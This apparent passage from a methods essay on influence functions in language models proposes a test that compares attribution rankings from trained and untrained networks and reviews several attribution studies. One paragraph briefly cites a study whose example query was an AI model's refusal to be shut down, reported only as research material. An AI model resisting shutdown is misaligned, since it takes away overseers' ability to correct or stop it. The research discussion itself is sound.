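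For each query, calculate Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of models. Let $r_{TT}$ be the average for pairs of trained models, $r_{UU}$ the average for pairs of untrained models, and $r_{TU}$ the average for a trained model and an untrained one from a different run. The main statistic is

$$R = \frac{r_{TU}}{\sqrt{r_{TT}\, r_{UU}}},$$

which estimates how strongly the reproducible part of the trained ranking correlates with the reproducible part of the untrained one. For a claim about a single checkpoint, replace $r_{TT}$ with the correlation between that checkpoint's two scorings, and average $r_{TU}$ over its own pairs only.

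The test calculates $R$ once over the whole pool and once within each query's 50 chosen passages. The 95% interval comes from resampling the relations and the training runs many times and recalculating $R$ each time, leaving out any pair that matches a run with itself. Resampling pairs of models instead would make the interval too narrow, because each model appears in many pairs. With only eight runs, the interval will still be rough.

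The decision rule is as follows:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A model's two scorings have a correlation below 0.8 | No verdict; reduce the compression and repeat |
| $r_{TT}$ is not clearly above zero | No support for claims about typical models |
| $r_{TT}$ is clearly above zero but $r_{UU}$ is not | The shared ranking comes from training; $R$ is too unstable to use |
| The interval for $R$ is entirely below 0.5 in both calculations | The ranking depends mostly on learning |
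| The interval for $R$ is entirely above 0.8 in either calculation | The ranking was mostly there before training |
| Anything else | Partial dependence; report $R$ and its interval |

The untrained ranking accounts for about 25% of the variation in the trained one when $R$ is 0.5, and about 64% when $R$ is 0.8.

The two calculations can disagree. In an invented example, the whole pool gives $r_{TT} = 0.40$, $r_{UU} = 0.50$ and $r_{TU} = 0.12$, so $R$ is 0.27. Within the chosen passages, the values are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.34, and $R$ is 0.86. Training has reordered the thousands of irrelevant passages but hardly changed the order of those that share words with the query. If the interval around 0.86 lies above 0.8, the method fails, because the passages that share words with the query are the most likely to appear in a list someone reads.

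The test should also check each query's list by averaging the eight untrained rankings for that query and marking the top 1%, which is 205 passages. If a marked passage appears in a trained model's top ten, it should not count as evidence of what the model learned, because an untrained network would have picked it too. The passage may still have taught the model the fact. By chance alone, about one list in ten would contain a marked passage, so one or two in a list mean little for the method as a whole, while eight or nine mean that the list provides almost no evidence about training.

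## Whether influence in language models follows what they learned

No published randomisation test covers a language model that generates text, so the evidence has to come from other experiments. These compare models of different sizes, checkpoints from one training run, or models trained with and without certain sentences. For each result, we need to ask whether similarity between texts could also explain it.

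Grosse and colleagues provided the first such evidence in 2023. For larger models, the top-ranked texts tended to match the query in theme more than in wording, as they did for the assistant's refusal to be shut down. They also found that influence fell to nearly zero when they reversed the key phrases. For example, a training sentence that names a country and then its capital would influence a query with the same order but hardly affect one that names the capital first.

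BM25 ignores word order, so shared words alone can't explain that result. An untrained transformer might still produce the same result. Each position in a language model receives information only from earlier tokens, so a model with random weights has the country among its inputs when it predicts the capital in one order but not in the other. The comparison between sizes is also hard to interpret, because a larger model differs in architecture as well as in what it has learned. Random weights seem unlikely to connect a refusal to be shut down with a story about a ship's computer, but this is one example from a list that people judged by reading. Scores from untrained copies of both models would show how much of the difference comes from learning.

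### The same examples at different checkpoints

A score that depends only on the texts can't change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tracked the influence between fixed pairs of examples across training checkpoints. It used Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function, which scores two examples by the covariance of their losses.

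They expected large changes because networks often learn in stages. Suppose the plausible weights at some moment fall into two groups, $U$ and $V$, from before and after the network learns a certain distinction. The covariance of the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ is then the average covariance within the groups plus

$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}),$$

where $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the groups and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in group $U$. If learning the distinction lowers both losses by 2, this extra term is 1 when the groups are equally likely and only 0.19 when one of them has a probability of 95%. Influence can therefore peak while the network is learning something that matters to both examples. It can also change sign if the examples are related differently before and after.

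Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn the sparrow's features, but it hindered this later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds.

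The gradient similarity between two examples can change sign during training. For example, with invented numbers, suppose the target output is (2, 1) for a dog and (2, -1) for a sparrow, where the first number separates animals from plants and the second separates mammals from birds. If the network starts by predicting (0, 0) for both, the dot product of their error signals is 4 - 1 = 3. Once it predicts the first number correctly, only the errors in the second remain, and the dot product is -1. The gradient similarity at the output layer also changes sign, as long as the dot product of the hidden activations is positive.

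Resemblance between the inputs can't explain this change. Each object has its own input unit, so the inputs for the dog and the sparrow never have anything in common during training. Retraining the network without the dog produced a similar pattern of help and harm over time. When Lee and colleagues left out an example for only a short period, the losses changed most if that period coincided with the example's peak influence.

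They also report sudden changes in language models. Influence between tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters and tokens that continue a repeated pattern, rose or fell at known stages of training. This is direct evidence that some influence scores depend on learned weights. But it concerns individual tokens, and the passages ranked most influential could stay the same while those scores change. Comparing a trained model's full rankings with those from the checkpoint saved before training would test this.

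Kim and colleagues found a relationship between gradients that holds at every stage they examined. They took questions from five benchmarks and wrote the answers in each of seven formats, such as true or false, a choice from A to D, or JSON (a format for structured data), which gave 35 datasets in which the task and the answer format varied independently. They averaged the gradient cosines between 64 examples from each dataset, then used the average cosine within each dataset to correct for noise, as in the proposed protocol's statistic $R$.

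Different benchmarks with the same type of answer format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while the same benchmark in two different types of format had a cosine of about zero. Format mattered more than task at ten checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, from 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, as well as at ten Pythia checkpoints and in the fine-tuned versions of OLMo.

A preference that appears early and never reverses could come mostly from the texts and the architecture. But a model trained on a billion tokens has already learned something about formats, and averages over whole datasets can stay constant while the ranking of individual examples changes. Running the same 35 datasets through untrained models would take little compute and show whether the preference exists before training.

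### Training without a pattern or fact

Sindlinger and colleagues controlled what their models could learn by removing every sentence they could find that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or set of facts. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. For the main analysis, they kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. If influence follows what a model learned, scoring with the full model should rank the removed sentences near the top for those queries.

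The models had the same architecture as GPT-2 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, so each score is the difference in influence between the two. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction along each direction. The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last four columns show the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern.

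| Pattern | Example | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
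| Question word next to its noun | Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | Similar to K-FAC |

BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly because searching for "himself" is enough to find sentences containing "himself". It also matched K-FAC on the questions. For these two patterns, the top-ranked sentences are no evidence that influence scores capture more than a word search does. K-FAC did better than BM25 on the other two, so shared words don't fully explain its results there. But an untrained network is also sensitive to things BM25 ignores, such as the order of "there", "are" and "few".

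These figures also depend on having an incorrect sentence to subtract. For an ordinary answer from a language model, researchers usually have only the answer. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, K-FAC found far fewer sentences with reflexive pronouns or with words like "anymore".

The estimates also vary with technical choices. On 16 query pairs for each pattern, the researchers compared K-FAC and EK-FAC scores computed with several methods of compressing the gradients. Scores from a method that compresses the query gradients had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the other methods. All the scores came from the same trained model, so differences in the weights can't explain the disagreement.

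The methods found relevant sentences less reliably for facts than for most grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. The figure was 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse when the researchers subtracted the score for an incorrect answer, but improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

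It is also unclear how many of these facts the models learned from the removed sentences. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse was true of 158 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can help by removing competing answers. A model that has never seen "Warsaw" is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their data in different orders, so chance could explain some of the 158 facts, and if it does, it would explain some of the 261 as well. The evidence is stronger for reflexive pronouns, where the corresponding numbers were 354 and 103.

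The filtered model would make a better control than random weights for some purposes, but Sindlinger and colleagues used it only to choose queries and report no influence scores from it. It starts from the same initial weights as the full model and learns most of the same things, so its errors should be of similar size. If the removed sentences ranked just as high in the filtered model, their high rank in the full model couldn't be evidence that the full model had learned from them. This comparison would need accurate filters, but in the researchers' manual check, the filter for "there" sentences caught 78% of them, and the filter for questions caught only 62%.

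### Learned and unlearned queries

Sindlinger and colleagues also used the full model to score queries that didn't meet their test for learning. They varied how strict the test was. At its strictest, the full model's log-probability for the correct sentence had to exceed that of the incorrect one by 5, making the correct sentence about 148 times as probable.

The top ten sentences contained the pattern or fact more often for learned queries than for unlearned ones, with two exceptions across all thresholds and properties. For three of the four grammatical patterns, the gap was largest when the thresholds required the full model to strongly prefer the correct sentence and the filtered model not to prefer it at all. This is what we'd expect if influence scores depend on what the model learned. The gap was small for reflexive pronouns and for questions, the two patterns on which BM25 did well.

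The comparison holds the weights fixed and changes the query, so the result could have another explanation. The training data may contain more close matches for some queries than for others. Close matches would help the model learn those queries and would also make the relevant sentences easier for any method to find. Running BM25 on the same queries would test this. If BM25 also did better on the learned queries, the gap between learned and unlearned queries would be weak evidence that influence scores depend on learning. An untrained copy of the model could be a second control, because it has learned none of the queries.

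Some samples were also small. Only 33 queries about words like "anymore" met even the loosest test for learning, and few of the facts in the 5.6-billion-token experiment met the stricter tests.

### Removing sentences that only resemble the pattern

Many of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten lacked the pattern but had something related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself". Ranking such a sentence highly is not a mistake if the model learned from it.

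Dai and colleagues tested this by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contain the phenomenon directly. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model from the same initial weights, with the training sentences in the same order. They repeated this for each of their five models and tested the retrained versions on sentence pairs they had not used in the scoring.

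For every phenomenon in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest and, for the five phenomena with enough direct examples, more than removing 60,000 of those examples.

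The damage was fairly specific to the targeted phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of 0.3. The average loss was 2.2 points for other phenomena in the same grammatical category and 0.4 for those in different categories. This suggests the method isn't just selecting sentences with large gradients that affect every phenomenon. It does have some general preference for certain sentences, though, since lists for phenomena in different categories shared an average of 5.8% of their sentences, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance.

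Dai and colleagues also measured how closely the influential sentences matched the structure of each phenomenon. Their rules for direct examples combine several conditions, such as a verb with a reflexive object and a relative clause inside the subject. The influential sentences met a larger share of these conditions than the random ones did, by a factor of 1.3 to 62 (median 4.7). They also met a larger share than the BM25 group did for 9 of the 11 phenomena that the researchers could compare.

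This is the best evidence so far that influence scores can find useful training data that word search misses. But it doesn't show that the scores depend on learned weights, partly because BM25 was a weak baseline. It searched for every word in the query sentences, including incidental ones. For example, one query contrasts "didn't investigate themselves" with "didn't investigate itself" in a sentence about patients who can sell a couch, and BM25 searches for "patients" and "couch" as well as "themselves".

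The influence score compares the two versions of the sentence, and their gradients cancel at every position before the first word that differs. The word "themselves" therefore affects the score much more than "couch", and would do so even with random weights. Dai and colleagues list "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as one of the influential sentences for this phenomenon. A search for only the words that differ between the two versions might also find it.

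Influence scores from an untrained network might select many of the same sentences. The researchers could test this by computing scores from the initial weights, removing the top 60,000 sentences, and retraining. They already have those weights, because every retraining run starts from them. If this removal did as much damage as removing the sentences selected with the learned weights, then using the learned weights would not have improved the selection.

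The extra damage was usually greatest for phenomena the models had learned poorly, and its rank correlation with accuracy before removal was -0.78. Two of the phenomena with large losses had accuracies of 55% and 31% before removal, when guessing would give 50%. The scoring may contribute to this pattern, because it gives the most weight to sentence pairs the model gets wrong. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing sentences may only shift the model's preferences for the artificial sentence templates in the test.

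Pairs involving "only" were one exception. The models got 82% of them right, but removing the influential sentences lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random ones did. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model has learned something, and this also makes it harder to divide queries into learned and unlearned.

### How much shared words and formats explain

Sindlinger and colleagues measured word overlap by counting how many of the highly ranked sentences with a given pattern used the same key word as the query. For the 5.6-billion-token model, 96.3% of the sentences with a reflexive pronoun had the same pronoun as the query, and 3.5% had a different one. For words like "anymore", the figures were 79.0% and 17.4%.

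A model with a general rule for reflexive pronouns might be expected to learn about "himself" from sentences with "herself". There is little sign of this in the scores, but the effect could be hidden by the subtraction. If the incorrect version of the query contains "herself", training sentences with "herself" support that version, which lowers their scores. Repeating the count with rankings based on the correct sentence alone would be more informative.

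Format also affects which examples researchers select for fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues examined the published selections of LESS, which picked the top 5% of 270,000 examples for each target task. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool. When the target called for written-out reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common.

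None of the target tests was in the pool, so LESS couldn't have been picking out copies. But examples in the right format often improve test scores. Kim and colleagues accept this, but dispute the claim that the selected examples teach the same skill. They also cite work in which LESS did no better than random selection from large pools, and work in which matching the gradients of harmful examples mostly selected lists and maths questions.

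A measurement on whole corpora seems to favour word overlap even more strongly. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, measured how closely the average gradient for general web text aligns in direction with that for a Wikipedia-based target corpus. They built twelve versions of the web text. Some varied how close the documents were in topic to the target corpus, and others replaced names with the forms usual in that corpus. They report that two text statistics explain 77% of the variation in gradient alignment. One is the share of word pairs in the web text that also occur in the target, which accounts for most of the explained variation, and the other is repetition within the web text.

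The reported values for the twelve corpora don't support a simple link between shared words and similar gradients. The two corpora that share the most word pairs with the target, at 22.8% and 23.1%, have the two lowest alignments. A linear regression on those values, using the same two statistics, explains only about 7% of the variation, so the reported 77% must come from a different calculation. With twelve corpora in a few clusters, a flexible curve could fit well without being strong evidence of a link. Replacing names with the target's preferred forms also lowered the alignment, from 0.393 to 0.335.

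The figures above come from a model trained mostly on the target corpus. In a model trained only on web text, replacing the names changed the alignment by just 0.008, less than the variation between repeated measurements. That comparison used smaller samples of text, but it suggests that the effect of the names depends on what the model has learned. Wang and Kanamori note that they didn't evaluate methods such as TracIn or LESS, which score individual examples.

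### Influential text that doesn't state the fact

The best-known evidence against gradient methods for language models is that BM25 is better at finding text that states a fact. Chang and colleagues found this for TrackStar. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know and found that BM25 traced them better than TracIn did. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential for only 30% to 55% of questions.

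Defenders of influence functions can reply that a model may learn an answer from text that never states it. A model that often sees the word "Paris" becomes more likely to give it as an answer, even if the sentences don't mention France. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Retraining experiments that Sindlinger and colleagues cite also support this reply, since removing every sentence that contains both parts of a fact only partly prevents a model from learning it. Chang and colleagues' results support it too, because a training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the answer more than a step on one retrieved by BM25.

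The reply makes it reasonable to judge influence scores by their effect on the model, but it also makes any single list of influential texts hard to criticise, because almost any passage about Paris could have raised the probability of "Paris" a little. Dai and colleagues point out that when an influential text doesn't state the fact, we have no theory for deciding whether it is meaningful or noise. They suggest testing attribution methods on grammar instead, because linguists have theories about which constructions are related.

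An untrained network could produce a similar list of sentences about Paris, because texts that share tokens with the query rank highly there too. A list made up mostly of sentences that mention only one part of the fact is therefore compatible with both explanations. Comparing it with lists from untrained copies, as in the proposed protocol for Pythia-410M, would show which sentences rank highly without any learning.

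Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to solve the problem by changing what the score measures. As Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, the usual score finds training examples related to generic concepts in the query, not to the specific trait the researchers are interested in. The alternative replaces the query's loss with a measure $\phi$ of the concept itself, so that the score becomes

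$$\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Kowal and colleagues found that this version recovers the trait more directly. It should be less sensitive to incidental words in the query, since the exact wording no longer determines the left-hand gradient.

Measuring influence on a concept still requires a control with random weights, and makes that control harder to design. If the measure comes from a direction in the trained model's activations, that direction has no meaning in an untrained network. The trained and untrained models would then rank training examples differently even if both rankings mainly reflected shared words. Fitting a new measure to each model would be fairer, but an untrained network's activations still carry information about which words a text contains. A measure fitted to them might identify the concept by its typical vocabulary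 and rank many of the same training examples at the top.
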